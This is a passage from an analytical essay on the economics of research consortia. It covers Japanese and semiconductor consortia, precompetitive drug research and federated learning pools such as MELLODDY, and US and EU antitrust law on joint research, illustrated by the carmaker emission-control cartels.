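SEMATECH is a single case, and its members chose to join. Japan offers a larger sample. Sakakibara identified 237 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1998, found that frequent participation raised firms' research spending and productivity. Part of the effect came from greater spillovers within the consortia. In further tests on data from 1983–89, reported in *Supplemental Materials*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found that each additional consortium membership was associated with about 2–5% more American patents for the same research spending. In one test, each membership was also associated with about 1.4% more research spending, but this difference almost vanished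 when they compared each firm only with itself over time.

The increase in research spending, if real, contrasts with the fall at SEMATECH. Sakakibara offers a possible explanation. Firms with similar abilities tend to form consortia to share costs, while firms with different abilities tend to do so to learn from one another. In Sakakibara's model, firms in a consortium that spans several industries do more research of their own so that they can absorb what the others know. SEMATECH's members were all chip makers, so saving on duplicate work would have mattered more to them.

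In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara used data on about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 to study which worked best. With help from Japanese patent officials, they matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. They then counted members' patents in those categories before, during and after the joint research, and compared the counts with those of similar firms that had not taken part. They also counted the firms' U.S. patents. A Japanese firm has to translate and rewrite an application to file it in the United States, so it is likely to do this only for its more promising ideas.

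Both members and non-members patented more in the chosen fields after a consortium began, which suggests that governments and firms tended to pick fields that were already growing or that results spread to non-members. Members' patenting rose more, and the additional gain was about 5% in the comparison that best accounted for differences between firms and consortia.

That gain tended to level off or shrink between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew substantially. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research, so a member that made a useful discovery had a reason to wait and patent it alone after the consortium ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms did this. If so, they withheld results much as the models of hidden successes predict. The later growth may also reflect the time firms needed to build on what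 they had learned.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also tested several features of the consortia:

| Feature | Measure | Relationship with members' patenting |
|---|---|---|
| Potential spillovers | Similarity of members' existing patents | More patents in every comparison |
| Rivalry | How often members sold in the same product markets | Fewer patents in some comparisons, no clear effect in the strictest |
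| Basic research | Survey of research managers | More patents |
| Central control | Survey of research managers | No clear effect |
| Mix of industries | Survey of research managers | Fewer patents when tested without the other survey measures, no clear effect with them |

The finding on spillovers is the most secure, because it holds even when each firm is compared only with itself and the test controls for all other differences between consortia. A firm took out roughly 11% more American patents in the field when its similarity to its partners was 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the first premise, although similarity might also help because firms understand one another's work more easily.

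The results on the third premise suggest that rivalry between members does some harm, as Katz's model predicts, but they are too weak to show how much. The effect of basic research, which Katz also favoured, is clearer. Firms' decisions to join also fit this pattern. In separate work, Sakakibara found that firms joined consortia more often when their industry had weak competition and when they found it hard to keep the benefits of their research to themselves.

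Tighter central control was not associated with more patents, so the results give little support to a central laboratory as a remedy for withheld effort. The size of the budget also made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, but they acknowledge that they measured spending poorly. They had to assume that members divided each budget equally, and their data missed the parallel programmes that firms said they often ran in their own laboratories when a technology looked commercially promising. Some of the 5% gain could therefore have come from this private research.

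The Japanese results may also apply less well in other countries. Large Japanese companies typically employed researchers for life, and few moved to a competitor. American engineers already carried knowledge between firms when they changed jobs, as Sakakibara notes, so a consortium had less to add.

### imec and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The best-known shared chip laboratory today is imec in Belgium, founded in 1984. Chip makers and equipment suppliers from many countries pay to join its research programmes, and imec's staff work alongside researchers on loan from these companies. According to CSIS, public funding still provides about a quarter of imec's budget and is an important reason for its survival. The European Union has chosen imec to host a €2.5 billion pilot line for chips smaller than the 2-nanometre generation.

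The United States tried to build a successor to SEMATECH through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside about $11 billion for semiconductor research. The main research body was to be the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies, universities and government with a much wider remit than SEMATECH's. CSIS warned that the wider remit would make it harder for members to agree on what to study, and thought the centre very unlikely to meet its planners' goal of supporting itself within five years.

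The centre lost its operator before it could test either prediction. In August 2025, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run the centre, arguing that officials had set Natcast up unlawfully. SEMATECH's members kept their consortium going after federal funding ended, but by then they had worked together for nine years.

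## Precompetitive drug research

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, the drug's target, and changing what that protein does. Rival companies often develop different molecules for the same target. If the target does not matter for the disease, all of their drugs will fail, so each company's trial also tests the idea behind its rivals' drugs. The battery makers were in the same position with their electrolyte. But drug companies have to register their trials publicly, and they usually announce when they stop developing a drug, so economists can measure how much rivals learn from one another.

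### After a rival's trial fails

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed about 10,600 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Estimates of the average cost of a phase II trial range from $13 million to $80 million, and about 16% of projects that start one eventually win approval. The median project with a known target had five competing projects aimed at the same target.

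Krieger looked at how often firms dropped a project in the six months after a rival's drug failed, and compared these projects with others for the same disease that had spent as long in phase II without recent news of a rival's failure.

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same target, same disease | +109% |
| Same target, different disease | +17% |
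| Different target, same disease | No clear change |

In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition. A firm learns little from a rival's failure with a different target, but that failure leaves more of the market to the remaining firms. After such failures, firms became more likely to continue their own projects only where they had few competitors.

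Firms dropped an average of only 1.2% of projects each quarter, so the 109% increase brought the rate to about 2.5% after the most relevant kind of failure. At that rate, they would still be pursuing roughly 95% of the projects exposed to such news six months later.

Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca's projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's target and half from unintended effects elsewhere in the body. A failure of the second kind is much weaker evidence about the safety of a rival's molecule. Firms often don't disclose in a press release which kind of failure occurred, and they may publish the detailed results years later or never. A pool would therefore still give rivals useful information, even though the law already makes the existence of each trial public.

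Krieger roughly estimates that firms unable to learn from rivals' failures would have kept phase II projects running 3.7% longer in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The estimate doesn't show whether the firms that stopped projects were right to do so.

These results support only half of the first premise. Rivals do learn from trials they haven't paid for, but it is less clear that they wait for those trials. A company normally patents a molecule long before it can sell it, so it loses a year of protected sales for each year it waits. Krieger therefore assumes that firms don't delay trials to free-ride. To check this, Krieger compared firms that had entered phase II before the failed rival with firms that had entered after it. Both groups responded in much the same way.

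Firms seem to take more risks when more rivals are working on the same target. Projects with more than the median number of such rivals were 24% more likely to end at any given point in phase II. Krieger attributes this to firms starting on weaker ideas when they expect early warning from other companies' results. This is closer to the encouragement effect in the bandit models than to free-riding.

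It can also lead firms to crowd into the same targets. Krieger points out that this may be sensible for each firm and still leave the industry testing too narrow a range of ideas. In clinical trials, then, the problem may be too few different targets more than too few trials. Waiting is more plausible earlier, when nobody has a molecule to patent and a firm would have to pay to find out whether an obscure protein is linked to a disease. The large drug consortia mostly work at that stage.

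### Three consortia

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), the Accelerating Medicines Partnership (AMP) and Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) all combine company and public money, but they pool different things.

| | Who pays | What members pool | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC, since the early 2000s | Drug companies, charities and governments | The cost of shared laboratories and the choice of proteins to study | Anyone, because the SGC takes no patents |
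| AMP, since 2014 | The US National Institutes of Health, ten companies at the start, and non-profits; about $230 million for the first five years | Money and decisions about which biological leads to pursue | Anyone can use the data |
| IMI, since 2008 | The European Union and drug companies, about half each; €2 billion at first and €3.3 billion from 2014 | Company staff, data and materials, alongside publicly funded academic work | The partner that produces a result owns it, and the others in the project get access |

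The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) works out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins and makes chemical probes, molecules that block one protein so that researchers can see what the protein does. Its sponsors get no exclusive rights, but they can nominate proteins for study, and the SGC keeps the list of nominations confidential until it releases the results. A company can thus have a protein studied without telling its rivals.

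In 2010, SGC researchers in Oxford and colleagues at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston published a probe called JQ1, which blocks a family of proteins that few companies had tried to target. They gave it to other laboratories, and several companies later took their own drugs against these proteins into trials. The pool may have opened up a new target, but companies might have pursued it anyway, since GSK had been developing similar molecules independently and published one the same year.

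AMP began with Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, and the autoimmune diseases rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. In the Alzheimer's programme, academic teams have published a list of several hundred proteins that might make good drug targets. Companies can draw on the list, but someone still has to pay to find out which of the proteins matter.

IMI gives its public money to universities, other non-commercial partners and small firms. The large companies receive none of it and contribute mostly in kind, for example by lending scientists or supplying data. IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, has a budget of about €2.4 billion and includes makers of medical devices. One of its projects, LIGAND-AI, adopts the SGC's open approach. EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data* describes how Pfizer and the SGC lead 18 partners who will measure how drug-like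 molecules bind to thousands of proteins and publish the data.

Matched budgets like IMI's don't show that companies did more research. A company can count the time of scientists who would have worked on the same problem anyway, and it has an incentive to propose topics it already planned to study. Measuring any extra research would require comparing members with similar non-members, and such comparisons proved hard to interpret for SEMATECH.

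### How federated learning works

Drug companies' most valuable data concern molecules they have not yet patented or published. Disclosing a molecule's structure can make it impossible to patent, so companies can't simply put these data in a shared archive. Federated learning lets them train a model on all of the data while each company keeps its data on its own computers.

Suppose two companies want to predict how toxic a molecule is from how easily it dissolves in fat. Their model has a single number, w, the increase in toxicity for each extra unit of fat solubility.

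1. A coordinator sends both companies the same starting model, with w = 1.0.
2. Each company adjusts w to fit its own molecules better. Company A has 300 molecules and arrives at 1.4. Company B has 100 and arrives at 0.8.
3. Both send the coordinator their new value of w, and nothing else.
4. The coordinator averages the values, giving A three times the weight because it has three times as many molecules. The result is 1.25.
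5. Both companies receive the new model and start again from step 2.

Company B learns that fat solubility matters more than its own data suggested, but it doesn't learn which of A's molecules showed this. Real models have millions of adjustable numbers or more, so their updates carry much more information. Someone who studied the updates might be able to reconstruct some of the data used to make them. Pools therefore need to test their models against such attacks.

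### MELLODDY

Ten drug companies tried federated learning at scale in MELLODDY, an IMI project that ran from 2019 to 2022. The project had 17 partners in all, according to NVIDIA, whose processors it used.

The companies wanted to predict the results of assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. The choice of assays is itself secret, because it reveals which targets a company is pursuing. MELLODDY therefore split the model in two. The companies trained a shared part that turned each molecule's chemical features into a general description. Each company then fed this description into a private part that predicted the results of its own assays, as *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains.

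The companies exchanged gradients, which are lists of small adjustments to the model that would reduce its errors on their own data. The platform combined the gradients from all the companies to update the shared part of the model, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*. No company saw another's molecules or assay results.

The project trained its models on more than 2.6 billion data points, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. Its main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that each of the ten companies ended up with better models than it could train alone. A company could count as having gained if its models got better at identifying which molecules were active, at predicting how active they were, or both. These gains were measured overall, so predictions for some individual assays may have got worse.

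The gains seem to have been small. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, reports that people in the industry generally considered them modest. One possible reason is that large drug companies already had so much of this kind of data that their rivals' results added little. MELLODDY did show that ten competitors could agree on a design, keep it running and all gain from it, which was far from certain when they began.

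### Protein structures from several companies

Companies have gained more from pooling scarce data. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. Researchers train them mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have built large private collections of such structures over decades.

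Apheris, a Berlin company, runs a network of nine drug companies that use federated learning to train models on these collections. In the first project, five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) took OpenFold3, an open model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, and trained it further on 20,167 private structures in under ten weeks. They then tested it on 1,056 others. To limit overlap with the training data, each company chose test structures from projects that its rivals were unlikely to have worked on.

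| Model | Accurate contact between protein and drug | Drug molecule in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after training on five companies' data | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The "right position" means within about two ångströms, or two ten-millionths of a millimetre. On a widely used public benchmark, models of this kind place more than 75% of molecules correctly. The figures in the table are much lower, which suggests that public tests greatly overstate what the models can do for a company working on a new drug.

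Two comparisons make it likely that pooling caused the improvement. 网易 reports that a version of OpenFold3 trained only on newer public data did clearly worse than the federated model. The federated model also beat every version trained on a single company's structures. It improved even at predicting how proteins bind to one another, which nobody had trained it to do. On 443 protein-protein complexes, it reached the required accuracy for 62.6%, compared with about 40% for public models.

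These results come from the project's organisers, and the companies supplied the test structures. The team has not published scores on public benchmarks or comparisons with the latest models. The model still puts more than half of drug molecules in the wrong position. But NetEase quotes Gabriele Corso, chief executive of Boltz, as saying that his company saw a clear improvement when it trained its own models on drug companies' private data, which makes the result more believable.

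The team tried to extract training data from the finished model and found no usable leak. It also noted that attackers could confirm that a molecule was in the training data only if they already had its full experimental structure. Converting the companies' files to a common format was the hardest part of the work.

### Who gets the model

The SGC gives its results to everyone, including companies that paid nothing. In the AISB network, only companies that take part in a project receive the model, and they own it. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes a report in Nature that there were no plans to release it to anyone else. Restricting access this way removes much of the incentive to let rivals train the model and then use it for free, even without an agreement on how much research each member does.

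A member could still hold back its best structures, because nobody else can see its data. Contributions may also differ in size. If one company supplied 10,000 of the roughly 20,000 structures and another supplied 1,000, the pool would double the first company's training data and increase the second's twentyfold, yet both would get the same model. The larger contributor would gain less accuracy and would help a competitor catch up.

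Even so, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have signed up again, joining AstraZeneca in a second project, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly molecules bind to their targets. The returning companies presumably found the first round worthwhile, like the SEMATECH members who kept paying after the subsidy ended. Astex and Takeda are not among the second project's four founders.

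Eli Lilly set up a different arrangement, TuneLab, in September 2025. Lilly trains models on its own safety and preclinical data, which it values at more than $1 billion, and lets small biotechnology companies use them for free. In exchange, these companies contribute their data through federated learning, as Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) describes. A large firm with many small partners doesn't have to negotiate with its main rivals and decides on its own what to offer.

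Open projects have to produce new data, since companies won't publish their old data. OpenBind, a British government-funded project, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules within five years of its start in June 2025. Its first release covered 699 molecules bound to one viral protein, with binding strength measured for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). If OpenBind comes close to its target, a private pool of 20,000 structures will lose much of its advantage.

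A company that thinks it is ahead may prefer not to share. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a model more powerful than AlphaFold 3 but did not share it, Scientific American reported. DeepMind had made earlier AlphaFold models available to other researchers.

### New targets and new medicines

Federated learning works best where many companies have already collected data, which makes it a poor tool for starting research on neglected targets. The structures in the AISB project came from the companies' active drug programmes, so most are of proteins that at least one company had already chosen to pursue. A better model could make it cheaper to try a new protein, but higher accuracy on old projects doesn't show that companies have tried new ones.

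The method also can't help when the whole industry has too few observations. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) identifies two areas where this is a problem, how drugs behave in living bodies and whether they work in patients. Clinical trials answer these questions at great expense, and Krieger found that rivals learn from one another about them. The drug industry has therefore pooled billions of chemical data points but has done much less to pool the results of its most expensive failures. This fits Vertinsky's complaint that companies cooperate where they need it least, although they did guard their data on chemical structures.

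It is too early to look for medicines that came from federated learning. MELLODDY, a federated learning project among drug companies, ended only in 2022, and its leader put the average time to bring a drug to market at 13 years. The Structural Genomics Consortium and the Innovative Medicines Initiative have had longer, but a company that builds on open results spends many years and most of the money on its own work, so it is very hard to tell whether a resulting drug would have existed without these programs.

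Companies usually stop sharing once they have a candidate drug, because they need exclusive sales to pay for the trials. Suppose a phase II trial costs $50 million and a phase III trial, the larger final test, costs $150 million. Krieger cites figures showing that about 32% of phase II projects reach phase III and half of those win approval. The expected cost is 50 + 0.32 × 150 = $98 million per project. With a 16% chance of approval, an approved drug has to earn about $610 million in profit for the company to break even, before interest.

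A company that expected to earn $700 million as the only seller would run the trials. If five companies shared the costs and all sold the drug, competition might reduce their combined profit to $400 million. Their expected return would then be 0.16 × $400 million = $64 million, less than the $98 million cost. As in the battery makers' price war, sharing the costs wouldn't be enough to make the companies go ahead, even though patients would have benefited from the lower price.

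That argument doesn't apply to a drug that has already failed, since it has no sales to protect. Companies could share the full trial data on failed candidates and keep the data on successful ones to themselves. But a company often has a second molecule for the same target in development, and the data on the first would show its rivals which faults to avoid. Preparing the data would also cost money, and other companies would get most of the benefit. Akcigit and Liu's payments for reporting dead ends address this problem, but none of the pools described here pays its members to report their failures.

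## Antitrust law on joint research, and the risk of collusion

The meetings, shared laboratories and staff exchanges that help a pool's members trust one another could also help them fix prices. The fifth premise is that a venture doesn't become a means of restraining competition, and that the law permits it. American and European authorities accept most joint research. But their safe harbours, the conditions under which they treat an agreement as lawful in advance, mostly exclude industry-wide pools, which in theory do the most to correct free-riding.

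### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Since 1911, the Supreme Court has read the Act as covering only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would prohibit most contracts, because a battery maker that promises its output to one customer can't sell it to another. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so two battery makers that decide together not to test an electrolyte may violate it, but one that decides this by itself does not.

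Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide customers, are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the firms can then point to ways it helps competition. The challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2026), a research group, complains that this analysis is slow, expensive and often unpredictable, even for harmless arrangements.

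An agreement between rivals can be per se illegal even if it saves them money on research. The 2000 guidelines of the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice give the example of two carburettor makers, out of only three in the market, that agree that one will design and make carburettors for even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered years. They avoid duplicate design work but combine nothing, and carmakers have one fewer supplier each year. The agencies would probably have called this per se illegal. They would have applied the rule of reason to two software firms that combined their developers to write a better program. Battery makers that want to avoid testing the same electrolyte twice are therefore safer running one joint trial than agreeing that one of them will stay out.

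Private claimants who win an antitrust case normally recover three times their losses, plus legal fees. They can collect the whole sum from any one member of the conspiracy, and that member can't make the others contribute. If a pool of four battery makers illegally cost its customers $20 million, the smallest member could have to pay $60 million. A firm might stay out of a useful pool because of that risk, even if it thought a lawsuit unlikely.

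### What Congress gave research ventures

Congress reduced the antitrust risk to firms that do joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Courts can't treat forming or carrying out a joint research venture as per se illegal, and must judge whether it is reasonable. This applies whether or not the members tell the government about the venture.

Members can get further protection by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, within 90 days of signing an agreement, who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a short notice. *Title 15, Chapter 69* of the U.S. Code limits a claimant who later wins a case over the notified conduct to actual damages with interest. The battery makers' liability in the example would fall from $60 million to about $20 million. A claimant who brings a frivolous case may also have to pay the members'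 legal costs. But notification does not mean the government has approved the venture, and it can still sue to stop it.

Congress later widened the law twice. *Public Law 103-42* (1993) added joint production and related testing. Members of a production venture get the limit on damages only if its main facilities are in the United States and its owners come from countries that treat American firms fairly. In 2004, Congress extended the rule of reason and the limit on damages to standards bodies. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, cites this extension as a model for new technologies. But under the U.S. Code, these protections cover only the standards body, not the firms whose engineers sit on its committees.

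The law doesn't protect market division or needless exchanges of commercial information. It also doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture or require them to do such research, unless members need the agreement to stop one another from misusing confidential information. This matters for the second premise, that joint decisions correct the shortfall in research. The four battery makers have full protection when they commit money and staff to a shared laboratory, but not when they agree on how much each will spend in its own laboratory, as firms do in an R&D cartel. Excluded conduct isn't automatically illegal, but it is subject to ordinary antitrust law, including triple damages.

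### The American guidelines and their withdrawal

The statute specifies which test courts must apply, but not how a particular venture will fare under it. The 2000 guidelines explained how the two federal agencies would decide whether to challenge a venture. The agencies regarded most joint research as good for competition and worried mainly that members would use it to slow research down. That risk is higher when members already earn high profits from a product that the venture's new product would replace, or when few other firms have the specialised assets to do the research.

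One example in the guidelines involves three flashlight battery makers. Each has a patented process for making a battery that would last 100 years and could introduce one within two years. They would earn less in total if all three sold it than if none did, although the first to sell it could gain. The new battery needs a zinc part, so the firms agree to use only copper ones. The only effect of the agreement is to keep a better product off the market, and the firms do no work together, although they call it a technical standard. The agencies would probably have challenged the agreement as per se illegal.

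The agencies were more sympathetic to restrictions that prevent cheating within a real venture. In another example from the guidelines, two software firms jointly writing a word processor agree not to develop one separately. Each fears that the other will hold back its best ideas and use the venture to learn its partner's methods. The agencies accepted that there might be no practical, less restrictive way to prevent this, because know-how is hard to monitor. They were more doubtful about a promise to stop selling the firms' existing word processors, because each firm could check its partner's contribution to marketing more easily.

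The guidelines also contained two safe harbours. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. They also would not challenge a collaboration over its effects on innovation if at least three independent research efforts could closely substitute for it. Neither safe harbour covered per se illegal agreements.

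Suppose five equally large battery makers are each able to develop the new electrolyte. A pool of two would have 40% of the market, too much for the general safe harbour, but it would qualify for the research safe harbour because the other three firms have their own programmes. A pool of three or more would qualify for neither.

TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, calls the research safe harbour narrow and static. The guidelines' treatment of time supports that criticism. The agencies mostly considered an agreement's short-term effects and gave delayed benefits less weight because they are harder to predict. This is reasonable for a joint sales force but less so for research, because most of its benefits are delayed.

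The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the Federal Trade Commission. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that they argued the document failed to account for technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms, and that its safe harbours might have no basis in the antitrust statutes. They told firms to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. ICLE replies that the agencies wrote the safe harbours only to describe how they would use their resources, not to change the law. This seems right, but it also means firms lost less than some critics of the withdrawal suggest. The guidelines never prevented a customer or competitor from suing, and the protections of the 1984 Act remain in force.

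On February 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. The department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* asked which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies the guidance should cover. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, and the law firm Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) told clients to expect new guidelines "in the coming months". The agencies were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several former enforcers on the Chamber's panel wanted the safe harbours back. In November, members of the panel were still asking for guidance, this time on joint safety work by AI companies.

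### Europe's market-share limit

Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. A block exemption spares firms from proving this case by case. Under the 2023 regulation on research agreements, competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% when they sign. The exemption lasts for the research period and, if they exploit the results jointly, for seven years after the first sale. After that, it continues as long as their share stays within the limit, with a two-year grace period if they exceed it.

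| | American statute | American guidelines, 2000–2024 | EU regulation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifying firms get | Rule of reason, and single damages after notification | Agencies ordinarily don't sue | Exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements |
| Limit on size | None | 20% of the market, or three other research efforts | 25% of the market for competitors |
| Promise not to do separate research | Unprotected unless needed to guard confidential information | Judged case by case | Allowed in the same field until the joint work ends |

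ICLE wants the American agencies to adopt the 25% limit for research. It argues that two firms with a combined share of 22% can quickly confirm that their venture is lawful in Europe, while American firms have to pay for a long legal review or give up the venture. To support the higher limit, it cites Kamien, Muller and Zang's finding that research cooperation can benefit society. But in their model, the benefit depends on whether firms that share results also set budgets jointly, which a market-share limit doesn't take into account.

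It is also doubtful that small pools do more for research than large ones. In *Market shares, R&D agreements, and the EU block exemption*, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) examined the EU's previous regulation, which had the same 25% limit, by extending the standard models to markets where only some firms innovate and cooperate. One effect they found, which they call the outsider effect, can make cooperation increase firms' research precisely when their combined share is high. When every firm innovates, agreements can also be more beneficial at higher shares. They concluded that existing theory does not support restricting the exemption to firms with low shares.

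Theory doesn't always favour larger pools, however. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two firms do more research when they set their research budgets jointly if more than half of each firm's results leak to the other. Suppose a third firm sells the same product but learns nothing from the members' research. A member's research then takes some business from the outsider instead of from its partner, so joint budgets raise research if more than a third of the results leak between members. With two such outsiders, the threshold falls to a quarter. If the results leak to everyone, the threshold stays at half, and a small pool leaves out most of the firms that benefit.

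A market-share limit makes more sense as a guard against collusion. If two small battery makers secretly agreed to raise their prices, they would lose customers to other firms. An industry-wide pool best corrects free-riding, but it could also most easily become a cartel because its members would have no outside rivals to lose customers to.

### Smog control and the American carmakers

Carmakers' joint work on pollution shows how cooperation can hold technology back. In the early 1950s, as scientists linked the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust, American carmakers agreed through their trade association to work on the problem together. In 1955, they signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties.

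In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under section 1. It alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to introduce them only on dates that suited them all. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 to delay equipping cars sold outside California with a device that captures gases leaking from the engine. They could have installed it on their 1962 models nationwide but waited until 1963.

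The complaint also alleged that in 1964 the companies agreed to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by outside suppliers, which allowed it to require controls on 1966 cars. The carmakers soon said they could fit their own systems to those models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting the charges, so no court ruled on them, but their statement about the 1966 models is good evidence that they could have moved faster.

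The settlement barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them. It also required the companies to license their existing pollution-control patents to anyone, free of charge.

Even without an agreement to delay, the cross-licence would have weakened the incentive to do research, as in Katz's model. The incentive was weaker still for pollution control, because most of the benefit of cleaner air went to people other than the car's buyer, and a working device gave regulators a reason to require one on every car. Suppose the first of four carmakers to develop a device gains 2 in sales and reputation, but regulators then impose a cost of 1 on each of the other three. A carmaker deciding alone would develop the device, but the four deciding together would not, because they would lose 1 overall.

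Joint decisions about research correct free-riding when one firm's discovery helps its rivals. But when a discovery would impose a cost on rivals, firms that decide jointly will suppress the research, even if the public would gain far more than the firms would lose. The danger is greatest when members agree on how far or how fast each will go. If the carmakers had shared a laboratory but remained free to use its results early or to go further on their own, each would still have had a reason to be first.

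### BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen

In July 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken Article 101 between 2009 and 2014. The companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more harmful nitrogen oxides, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

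The companies had agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, how far a car could travel between refills, and how much AdBlue an average car was expected to use, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. They broke competition law by agreeing not to compete to exceed the legal minimum. The Commission did not find that the agreed systems were illegal or that the companies had coordinated on the software that cheated emissions tests.

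It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, after reductions that partly reflected the novelty of the case. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted their part and settled.

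The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose without raising concerns. A common opening lets any driver use any pump, and a shared platform saves work, but neither determines how clean a company's cars will be. An agreement on tank size and refill distance does limit how clean they will be, although an engineer might see it as just another technical specification.

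Battery makers could apply the same distinction to safety. They could develop a common test for how easily a battery catches fire, share the results and publish a minimum standard. They would run a much greater risk of violating antitrust law if they agreed not to exceed the standard or advertise a safer battery.

### Safety as a defence

The American carmakers could not have escaped liability by arguing that competition would have led to rushed and unsafe devices. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from quoting prices before a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to bid very low and then cut corners, endangering the people who used their buildings and bridges.

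The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition, and that firms can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, so only Congress can make one.

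Safety gains can still count in favour of an agreement if they come through competition. Shared tests can help customers compare products, and joint research can give them a safer battery than any firm could make alone. The 2000 guidelines treated better quality as a benefit to competition, but rejected any claimed benefit "premised on the notion that competition itself is unreasonable".

An agreement to wait is harder to defend. Suppose four battery makers promise not to sell the new electrolyte until they have jointly tested it for five years. They might argue that the agreement benefits competition because customers will trust the product more and buy more of it. But if their real argument is that each would otherwise rush to market and people would get hurt, it closely resembles the engineers' argument. The promise could then be illegal even if it prevented many fires.

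One unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that the ruling arguably rules out weighing safety against lost competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. Another warns that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The two carmaker cases suggest a different abuse, in which companies cooperate on cleaner technology and use the cooperation to avoid providing it.

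### Whether research partners collude on products

These cases show that collusion through joint technical work can happen, but they do not show how often it does. *R&D Joint Ventures and Tacit Product Market Collusion* (Martin, 1995) explains why research partners might find it easier to keep prices high. Suppose a firm that undercuts an agreed price gains 10 at once, then loses 2 a year because its rival retaliates. If it discounts future income at 25% a year, the loss is worth 8 today, so it cheats. If the rival would also end a research venture worth 1 a year to the firm, the loss is worth 12, so the firm keeps to the agreed price. A valuable venture can support a cartel even if the members never discuss prices at its meetings.

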